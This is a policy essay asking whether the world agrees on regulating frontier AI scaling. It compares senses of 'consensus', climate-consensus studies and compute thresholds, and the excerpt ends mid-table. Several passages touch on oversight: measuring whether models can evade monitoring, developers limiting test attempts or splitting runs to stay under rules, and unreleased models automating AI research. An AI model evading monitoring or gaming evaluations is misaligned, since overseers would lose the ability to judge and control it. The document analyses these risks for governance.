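# Is There a Global Consensus on Regulating Unconstrained AI Scaling?

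## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build these systems. They make each generation more capable largely by scaling, which means putting more computing power, data and money into training and running it. Since early 2023, scientists, company executives and governments have argued over whether scaling can safely continue without binding rules. Some of those who think it cannot also claim that the argument is more or less settled and that the world agrees with them. Whether people and governments agree is a separate question from whether scaling is dangerous, because they could be wrong about the danger in either direction.

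### A strong claim and a weak one

In its strong form, the claim is that the world agrees that scaling AI without regulation is reckless and that governments must limit it. In its weak form, the claim is that concern about the practice is widespread and growing. People easily confuse the two, but they need quite different evidence. Polls, open letters and speeches can support the weak form. The strong form needs agreement both that unregulated scaling is reckless and that governments must limit it, and the governments with power over the companies have to share that agreement. A refusal by either the US or Chinese government would therefore seriously weaken the strong form without affecting the weak one.

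Much of the wording goes back to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In May 2024 the journal *Science* published a paper by Russell and 24 others on managing extreme risks from AI. In the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), Russell called it "a consensus paper by leading experts" and stressed that its proposal was strict government regulation, not codes of conduct that industry writes for itself. He said that increasing the capabilities of advanced AI systems "before we understand how to make them safe is utterly reckless".

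The remark is probably older than the press release. Common Dreams, a US news site, quotes Russell saying the same words to the *Guardian*, apparently about a version of the paper that came out in October 2023. Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, was already using the phrase "consensus paper" that month in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023).

Russell used both "consensus" and "utterly reckless" in the same statement, but did not join them in the way the strong claim does. The consensus was among 25 authors and covered a set of recommendations. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) concedes "a lack of consensus" in its abstract about how such risks arise and how to manage them, a few lines before calling itself a consensus paper. Both can be true, because a group can agree on what to do even when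 its field disagrees. Philip Torr, an Oxford professor and co-author, came closer to the strong claim in the press release, where he said of the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit: "The world agreed during the last AI summit that we needed action". But agreeing that action is needed falls well short of agreeing on limits, and Torr complained that the proposals were still vague.

Others have since found agreement elsewhere. In *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, Mary-Anne Williams saw "a rare and powerful alignment" across academia, business, politics and civil society. Williams was writing about the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. In September 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, used the word "consensus"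 for the view of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and other industry leaders that development needs to slow down. A week later, after the UN General Assembly opened, Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* welcomed a "groundswell" among world leaders. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous kinds of AI development.

These are agreements among different people about different things, and each had dissenters at the time. The institute recorded that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week as Aguirre's groundswell. Within a day of its consensus story, the Associated Press published another, which ABC News ran as *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Lexie White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* described developers rallying to the idea while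 policymakers struggled to find a consensus of their own. On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed a declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It lists "three fundamental areas of consensus", none of which is slowing or limiting development: the need for a clear regulatory framework; the urgent need for results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management; and the need for rigorous evaluation standards.

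The weak form is better supported. By September 2026 the heads of major AI companies were asking the UN to regulate their technology, and Amodei told it that badly managed AI could put all of humanity at risk, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The word "growing" needs qualifying, however. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) documented a year in which governments moved the other way. The 2025 statement on AI by the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, did not contain the word "safety", and Britain and the United States both removed the word from the names of their AI institutes. Official concern rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and rose strongly again in the autumn of 2026, so it could change again.

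### Frontier models, scaling and automated research

A model is the program produced by training, in which computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the program predicts its data well and then carries out tasks the way its developer wants. Bengio and colleagues use "frontier" for the few most powerful systems, which developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers. They want these systems to get the closest scrutiny because such systems will have the most hazardous and least predictable abilities. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is no longer there, so anyone who drafts a rule for frontier AI has to decide how to identify it.

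The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Bengio and colleagues reported that, at the time of writing, investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplying the three rates gives growth in effective scale of about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5), and only the first factor comes from increased spending. They also reported that the companies had enough cash in reserve to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger.

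With algorithmic efficiency improving 2.5 times a year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 4 × 10^25 next year and 1.6 × 10^25 the year after. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies, therefore misses increasingly capable models unless somebody keeps lowering it.

Developers also don't know in advance what a larger model will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues write that models gain abilities nobody programmed, and that developers often discover them only after release. They add that more computing power alone solves many problems of capability but not the problems of safety. This is the background to Russell's complaint that capability comes before understanding.

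Companies scale because it has worked and because their rivals are doing it. More capable models are worth more to customers, and Bengio and colleagues, though alarmed, think carefully managed AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards. Any leading company could in theory slow down at any time, as the Associated Press reporters in ABC News point out. But the companies are competing to build the most powerful model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings (OpenAI says it will not go public this year). The White House also does not want to lose the American lead over China. A developer that waits for better safety methods may fall behind one that does not. Industry's slowdown plans therefore depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

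The main US developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, whose R1 model set off record losses in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia in January 2025, as Kraus recounts. This geography matters more to the strong claim than the number of countries does, because the US and Chinese governments have direct authority over almost everyone who trains a frontier model. Other governments can decide who sells in their markets, but this gives them little power unless the market is large.

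Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing their successors, which includes writing code, running experiments and, at a later stage, choosing which experiments to run. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei wrote that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies. Coding is only part of research. But if better models do better research, and that research produces better models, the result is what the field calls recursive self-improvement. Capability could then rise quickly at a company that had bought no new chips, so a limit on computing power alone might not contain it.

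*Top AI Leaders call for slowing down AI development* (Oman Observer, 2026) dates Amodei's call for a global slowdown to 12 September 2026. Amodei calls this pacing, meaning deliberate control of the speed of frontier development. The plan includes an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei expects to be harder to agree on than either a ban on using AI to make biological weapons or a deal between the United States and its adversaries to test models before release.

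### Declarations, voluntary commitments, laws and treaties

A declaration is a statement of shared views by governments that creates no legal duty. Diplomats often choose the word on purpose, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, to show that they are stating aspirations and do not mean to bind themselves. (The label does not settle the matter. Britain and China called their 1984 agreement on Hong Kong a Joint Declaration, and it is a treaty. The test is what the parties intended.)

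The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is a declaration signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. No American or Chinese leader had signed it at its launch. The signatories want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but a company that ignores them breaks no rule. They also ask UN members to "explore creating", but not to commit to creating, an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, meaning checks that let the parties to an agreement tell whether the others are complying.

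A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or state that no court or treaty body can enforce. Such promises can change what companies do, but they can also lapse. In 2024 leading AI companies pledged at the Munich Security Conference to limit the risks of AI to elections. Kraus notes that many of them published progress updates, but the pledge expired at the end of that year and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called voluntary self-regulation by frontier developers "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter of 14 September 2026, which Global Issues covered in *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

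The Paris text of November 2026 is both a declaration by the governments and a voluntary commitment by the companies. The signatories commit, among other things, to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This promise does not yet require anything in countries that have no such standards.

A domestic law binds people and companies within one country's jurisdiction, and courts or regulators can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act works in much the same way across all member states. Such a law is much stronger than a promise, but lawmakers can undo it. In 2025 the US Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them, and Sweden's prime minister asked to pause the AI Act's rollout. A domestic law also does little about a foreign competitor that doesn't want to sell in the country.

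According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, a treaty must be a written agreement governed by international law, and its parties must intend to create legal rights and duties. The parties must also be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, so an AI company cannot be one. A treaty on scaling would bind governments, which would then have to bind the companies through their own laws.

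Negotiators first agree on a treaty's text and adopt it, which at a special conference normally takes two thirds of the states present and voting. Governments then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, as major ones normally do, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process and obliges it in good faith not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not bind it to the terms. For example, the United States was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024, but this did not make it a party.

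By ratifying a treaty, a state consents to be bound by it. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Even after ratification, the state's duties do not start until the treaty enters into force, typically once a fixed number of states have consented. The treaty then binds only the states that have consented. A state may also exempt itself from particular provisions by entering a reservation, unless the treaty forbids this.

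This process can take decades. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the source of most of these rules, needed 35 states to join and entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986 also needs 35 states, but it had only 34 in October 2026 and was still not in force.

Some treaties also require that certain kinds of state be among those that consent. Without such a clause, a treaty on frontier AI could receive a hundred ratifications and enter into force, yet bind neither of the two countries where nearly all the frontier companies are based.

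### From the 2023 letters to December 2026

The main events of 2023 were the open letter for a pause (March), the statement on extinction risk (May), the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Bletchley Park summit (November). The Seoul summit and the *Science* paper followed in May 2024, and the Council of Europe treaty received its first signatures that September. The Paris AI Action Summit took place in February 2025, and the superintelligence statement came out in October. The events of 2026 include the G7 meeting at Evian, Amodei's call for a slowdown (12 September), the leaders' Call for Control (21 September), the UN Security Council meeting on AI (23 September) and the Paris declaration (9 November). By early December 2026, no treaty limiting frontier development had followed.

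## What would count as a global consensus

"Consensus" can describe a near-unanimous vote, the prevailing view among scientists in a field, a diplomatic text that nobody blocked, or a coalition whose members want the same policy for different reasons. People who say the world agrees about AI draw on all four meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### Four kinds of agreement

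Near-unanimity means that almost everyone in a defined population accepts a proposition, as when 95% of the members of a professional society do. Anyone can check this by asking all the members or a random sample. Near-unanimity doesn't show that the members are right or have good reasons.

A scientific consensus exists when independent lines of evidence converge on a conclusion and the people who know that evidence best judge the question settled. Outsiders who can't weigh the evidence themselves then have good reason to defer to them. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, concede that consensus does not strictly prove anything about the physical world. A scientific consensus also can't settle questions that evidence alone can't answer, such as how much economic growth to give up for a reduction in risk.

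Diplomats use "consensus" in a much weaker sense, to mean that no state objects to the text. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines it as the absence of any formal objection. A delegation that dislikes a text may let it pass because the wording is vague, objecting would damage goodwill, or the text isn't binding. A statement by G20 ministers on AI, for instance, may show only that every member could accept the wording.

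The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where citizens of different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. People can agree on ordinary policies in a similar way. In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017) describe the Green Tea Party, a group of American conservatives who support rooftop-scale solar power mainly because it fits their libertarian values, and Rick Perry, who promoted wind power heavily as governor of Texas without accepting the scientific consensus on warming. On AI, one government might want mandatory testing because it fears losing control of the systems, and another because it fears terrorists.

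Rawls distinguished this from a truce, in which the parties accept an arrangement only because neither can currently win. His example was religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, which either side would have dropped if it had become dominant. An AI agreement that rested only on the current balance between the United States and China would have the same weakness.

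For the strong claim, scientific consensus is the right test of whether scaling is dangerous. Whether governments must limit scaling is partly a question of values, so an overlapping consensus, in which the parties agree on limits but not necessarily on the reasons for them, would be enough if it included the governments with authority over the developers.

### Knowing that others agree

People can agree without being able to act on their agreement. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters when a step makes sense only if others take it too.

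Suppose each of two AI companies values slowing down together at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down has an expected value of 4*p*, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 75%. So although both companies prefer a joint slowdown, each will race if it thinks the other has a 60% chance of slowing down. The first company may race even after learning that the second shares its preference. If it suspects that the second still doubts its willingness to slow down, it has reason to expect the second to race, and so to race itself.

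A public, simultaneous promise could fix this. But if racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 5, each company would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do, so the companies would also need verification and penalties.

An anonymous survey can measure agreement well, but participants learn what the others think only if somebody publishes the result. An open letter on AI is a good way for people who agree to find each other, but a poor measure of how many there are.

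### The 97% figure for climate change

*Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known attempt to measure a scientific consensus. It covered 11,944 abstracts of peer-reviewed papers from 1991 to 2011 that matched "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers who saw only the title and abstract rated each one on a scale from explicit statements that humans are the main cause of recent warming to explicit statements that humans cause less than half of it. Two people rated every abstract. They disagreed on 33% of the endorsement ratings at first and on 16% after comparing notes, and a third person settled the remaining disagreements.

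The raters found that 3,896 abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, 78 rejected it and 40 called the cause uncertain. The famous 97.1% figure is the share of these 4,014 abstracts that endorsed human-caused warming. The other 7,930 abstracts, about two thirds of the total, took no position. Including them lowers the share to 32.6%.

Both percentages are correct, and the choice between them depends on what silence means. Cook and colleagues argue that scientists stop restating what their field has settled. They have some evidence for this, because they also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Where the abstract had taken no position, the authors rated more than half of the papers as endorsing human-caused warming. (Only 14% of the authors they contacted replied.)

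Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise on papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125, discarded 282 as not really about climate, and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. They would rather define consensus as the absence of stated disagreement. A researcher who doubted that humans were changing the climate, they reason, would hardly publish study after study of the impacts without raising the question of cause. The choice of rule matters far more than the choice of study:

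| Treatment of abstracts that take no position | Cook and colleagues | Lynas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not endorsing | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Leave them out | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Count them as agreeing | 99.0% | 99.9% |

(The 31.1% and 99.0% are arithmetic on the published counts. The studies report the other four.)

Silence can reasonably be read as assent when nearly all work in a field takes a claim for granted, but not in the case of AI regulation. Most machine-learning papers never mention regulation because it isn't their subject, and nobody can infer an author's view of treaties from a paper on image recognition.

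The study drew much criticism. In *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), the economist Richard Tol objected that it omitted tests for systematic differences between raters, left many abstracts unaccounted for and did not explain how it kept the raters independent. Cook and colleagues had acknowledged that the raters accepted the consensus and might have leaned towards finding it. In *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*, they answered an earlier paper by Tol and traced its slightly lower estimate of the consensus to a calculation error that added about 300 nonexistent papers rejecting it. Tol disputed the study's method but agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming.

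Pearce and colleagues point out that an earlier study by the historian Naomi Oreskes had found 75% endorsement in a sample where Cook and colleagues, using a stricter rule, found 28%. Neither found any rejections in that sample. Their main objection is to how such counts are used, because "humans cause global warming" is a minimal claim, and agreement on it leaves most of the hard questions open. In 2013 the UN's climate panel could not give a best estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, because its lines of evidence disagreed. The claim was also strengthened when repeated. President Obama tweeted the 97% figure with the word "dangerous" added, though the study had not measured whether scientists thought the warming was dangerous.

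Pearce and colleagues also doubt that scientific agreement does much to produce treaties. Before the negotiations on the Montreal Protocol, which regulated ozone-destroying chemicals, people expected little despite claims of a scientific consensus. Pearce and colleagues attribute the treaty to the unexpected discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and to a reversal by the big chemical companies and the European Community. They cite and reject other accounts that credit the scientists' agreement.

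### The Oregon Petition

Arthur Robinson, a biochemist who founded the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, organised the Oregon Petition in 1998 to try to show that many scientists rejected the case for climate policy. It urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions. According to the petition's own website, quoted by Snopes in *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?*, 31,487 people had signed by October 2016, including 9,029 with PhDs.

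The organisers accepted anyone with a bachelor's degree in a field they considered scientific, including medicine, engineering and food science. Thirty-nine of the signers were climatologists, and Snopes calculated from the organisers' figures that only 12% had a degree of any kind in earth, environmental or atmospheric science. Inside Climate News estimated in *A Climate Deception Revisited* that at least 10.6 million people had earned qualifying degrees in the United States since the 1970–71 academic year, so the signers were about 0.3% of those eligible.

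The 31,000 names seem less impressive as 0.3% of 10.6 million people, but that percentage doesn't measure opinion either. Most of those people presumably never saw the petition, and not signing it was not a vote against it. To estimate support, we would need to know how many people received the card and how many of them threw it away because they disagreed.

Some of the signatures were also doubtful. To show how little the names were checked, critics got Star Wars characters and "Dr." Geri Halliwell, the pop singer, onto the list. In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed a PhD in a climate-related science and could identify 26. Of those, 11 still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign, three did not remember it, one had died and five never answered.

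Some people may have signed the petition because of how the organisers presented it. They mailed it with a letter from a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and a manuscript laid out almost exactly like an article in the Academy's journal. The Academy's *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998) denied any connection to the petition. It added that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript, and that the petition did not reflect the Academy's expert reports. One of those reports, from 1991–92, had concluded that greenhouse warming merited prompt responses despite considerable uncertainties.

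The 31,000 signatures and the 97% concern different propositions, though people often set them against each other. The petition denied that there was convincing evidence of "catastrophic heating", while Cook and colleagues asked whether humans were causing warming at all. A scientist could agree that humans were causing warming and still sign the petition without contradiction.

### Questions to put to any evidence of consensus

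Similar problems come up with letters, surveys and declarations about AI, and six questions catch most of them.

1. Which population? AI researchers, the American public and the member states of the UN can each be nearly unanimous while the others are split. A "global" consensus also needs a rule for weighing them, because a count of people, a count of states and a count of the states that host frontier developers can give three different answers.
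2. Which proposition? What matters is the exact text that people signed or the question they answered. The headline is often stronger.
3. What share? A list of signatures has a numerator and no denominator. Surveys of AI researchers do have a denominator, but the people who ignore the invitation may differ from those who reply.
4. How independent are the judgments? If the errors in *n* opinions have an average correlation of *r*, the opinions are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand opinions are worth about ten. Experts who rely on the same few arguments, or sign because a respected colleague did, add less than their numbers suggest.
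5. What does assent cost the signer? Posting a pre-printed card costs almost nothing. An employee who criticises an employer risks a job, and a state that ratifies a treaty accepts legal duties. Refusing can also be costly, and where it is, a signature is weaker evidence. Companies are a harder case, since a rule that costs a company money may cost its rivals more.
6. Who dissents? On a scientific question, a few dissenters with deep expertise matter more than many without it. For a treaty, power counts for more, and one refusal can be decisive if it comes from a state that hosts the leading developers.

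### Five propositions about frontier AI

The question about propositions needs the most care here, because "regulating AI" can mean anything from publishing test results to a worldwide halt. Most of the positions people take are combinations of five propositions:

1. Frontier AI poses serious risks.
2. Developers should be under binding rules.
3. Governments should acquire the ability to slow or halt development.
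4. Development should be slowed or halted now, or superintelligence prohibited until stated conditions are met.
5. States should bind themselves by treaty to limits.

Ruth, a hypothetical retired nuclear inspector, thinks a frontier model could help somebody make a biological weapon, so she accepts the first proposition. She accepts the second because she wants the law to require testing and incident reports, as it does for reactors. She accepts the third because she wants her government to know where the largest data centres are and to have the legal power to stop a training run. That capacity takes years to build, and she wants it in place before an emergency.

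But Ruth would not use the power today. She rejects the fourth proposition because she thinks testing can manage the dangers of current models and a halt would delay medicines people need. She rejects the fifth because she doubts that inspectors could detect a secret training run, and if they couldn't, a treaty would restrain only the states that kept their word. Her position is consistent. A pollster who asked whether she supported AI regulation would record a yes, and a campaigner for a halt could then cite her as part of a growing consensus.

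Someone can also accept a later proposition without accepting all the earlier ones. An official who thinks national rules would only hand the lead to foreign rivals might accept the fifth proposition but reject the second until a treaty is in place. Somebody else might accept the fifth but reject the fourth, because they want a treaty whose limits apply only once AI reaches a specified level of capability.

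It is risky to infer a consensus from separate results on each of the five propositions. Suppose 80% of a population accepts each proposition. If a different fifth rejects each one, nobody accepts all five.

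## What "unconstrained scaling" means, and which laws already limit it

Laws in the European Union, California and China already apply to frontier models. Scaling is still unconstrained in the sense that none of these laws caps the computing power a company may use to train a model. How much this matters depends on what companies are scaling, because a law that measures one ingredient can miss growth in the others.

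### What companies scale

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Researchers measure its errors with a number called loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. They often convert loss into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Training larger models on more text lowers loss, and for several years that was most of what people meant by scaling.

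In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing programs, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the article includes figures that companies normally keep secret. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. (Anthropic did not run all the tests with the same settings, so small differences may mean little.)

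Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on another index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. The change came in April 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing alone is weak evidence that these methods explain the faster growth, but Kaplan's comparison of models with nearly equal loss makes that explanation more convincing.

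Companies can also use more computing power when a model runs. Suppose an agent succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of its attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. With 50 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, without any retraining. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that standard evaluations limit how much computing power an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes both how difficult a task the agent can solve and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

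Automated AI research scales up the amount of research a company can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for the evaluator METR and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report three things that no compute threshold covers: how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power among uses.

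### Why regulators count operations

Regulators chose training compute because it is much easier to measure and control than the alternatives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons from the policy literature. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need a lot of hardware and electricity. Governments can deny people access by restricting the sale of advanced chips. And a law can specify a number of operations. Algorithms would be much harder to write a rule about because people can easily copy them or explain them to others.

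A developer can also estimate training compute before the run starts, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds as the technology changes and add other measures.

A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly an Nvidia H100, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% use. Training with 10^26 operations therefore takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. With 100,000 chips, this is 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, it would take nearly eight years, though they could do 10^24 operations in 29 days.

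Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, which gives a rough idea of what each threshold means in money:

| Training compute | Chips needed for 29 days | Price of those chips | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | $31 million | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty |
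| 10^25 | 10,000 | $310 million | EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | California and New York laws |

Renting is much cheaper than buying for a single run. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, while 1,000 chips would fit in an ordinary data centre. A low threshold covers more of the dangerous models but is harder to police.

Even at high thresholds, regulators mostly rely on what companies tell them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check whether a company had reported its compute accurately or disclosed all its training runs. A developer could also stay below a threshold by splitting a run between providers, or by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output).

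### What efficiency does to a fixed threshold

Algorithms may be improving much faster than the 2.5-fold a year that Bengio and colleagues reported. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on a single capability scale, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach would take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. The 29-day run that needed 100,000 chips would then need about 2,800.

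How long a rule lasts depends heavily on which estimate is correct. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. At 2.5-fold a year, it will take two and a half years.

Both calculations assume that efficiency gains work equally well at every scale, and many don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each input. It might improve efficiency by only 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. A small developer who copied the design would then gain much less from it than the company that published it. So 2.8 × 10^24 may be too low for somebody trying to match the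 frontier with a small cluster. Davidson thinks the effect matters little to whether AI research could speed up its own development, because companies probably measure their progress every few months at close to their current scale.

Rising investment causes the opposite problem. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, partly for this reason.

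A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of large models that have no new capabilities while missing efficient models that do. Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would apply to only about 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload steady. But the threshold would rise with every record run, so a model able to help make a biological weapon could drop out of regulation because somebody else had trained a bigger one.

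### Frontier models below 10^26

Signs of problems with compute thresholds appeared before 2026. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's.

Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026 raises a much more serious problem for the thresholds. It disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The same day, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss highly capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules.

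According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The word "most" matters more, because it leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply there. If they did, the threshold still covers the most capable models but misses the tier just below.

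The finding also may not apply to the rest of the industry. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but they keep their figures secret. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead. It expects the change to affect it more than most other developers, which makes the recommendation more credible.

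According to IT之家, McCandlish still considers computing power an important foundation of AI development, but attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Both can be true because companies use their chips to run the experiments that produce better algorithms, as well as to train the final model. The legal thresholds count only the computing power that goes into a model.

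### Triggers based on capability

Laws could instead regulate models by what they can do, for example by requiring a licence for any model that helps a novice make a pathogen or can carry out most of a company's AI research.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something halfway between the two approaches. Each company would adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Because loss measures the result of training, a company could not use better algorithms to avoid the limit, as it can with a compute limit. But Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Companies also measure loss on different text, so their figures can't be compared.

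Loss can also fall quickly without a matching rise in capability, whereas with the three Sonnet models capability rose while loss stayed flat. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, without an equivalent acceleration in capability. Researchers disagree about why.

Kaplan would combine three measurements: what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. This approach comes much closer to what people are worried about than a count of operations, but it is much harder to write into law.

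The main difficulty is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability trigger can't stop a training run from starting, though testers can check partly trained versions. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. An agent that seems safe with one attempt may not be safe with 50, so a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to stop at one. Ho and colleagues also note that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, after which the scores no longer separate the strongest models. Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

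A capability trigger also needs someone the public can trust to measure capabilities. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair commercial reason, and even a safety reason, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

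### Models that stay inside the company

Many laws apply when a company releases a model, which made sense when models couldn't do harm before release. Automated AI research changes this, because a model can speed up the development of its successors without being released.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A government that tested only released models would have underestimated how capable the most advanced models were. Testing only released models might also give companies a reason to keep their strongest models in-house, where the models could continue to do research.

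### The laws compared

No law in the following table limits training compute. In every binding law, the trigger determines only who has to test, report or disclose.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
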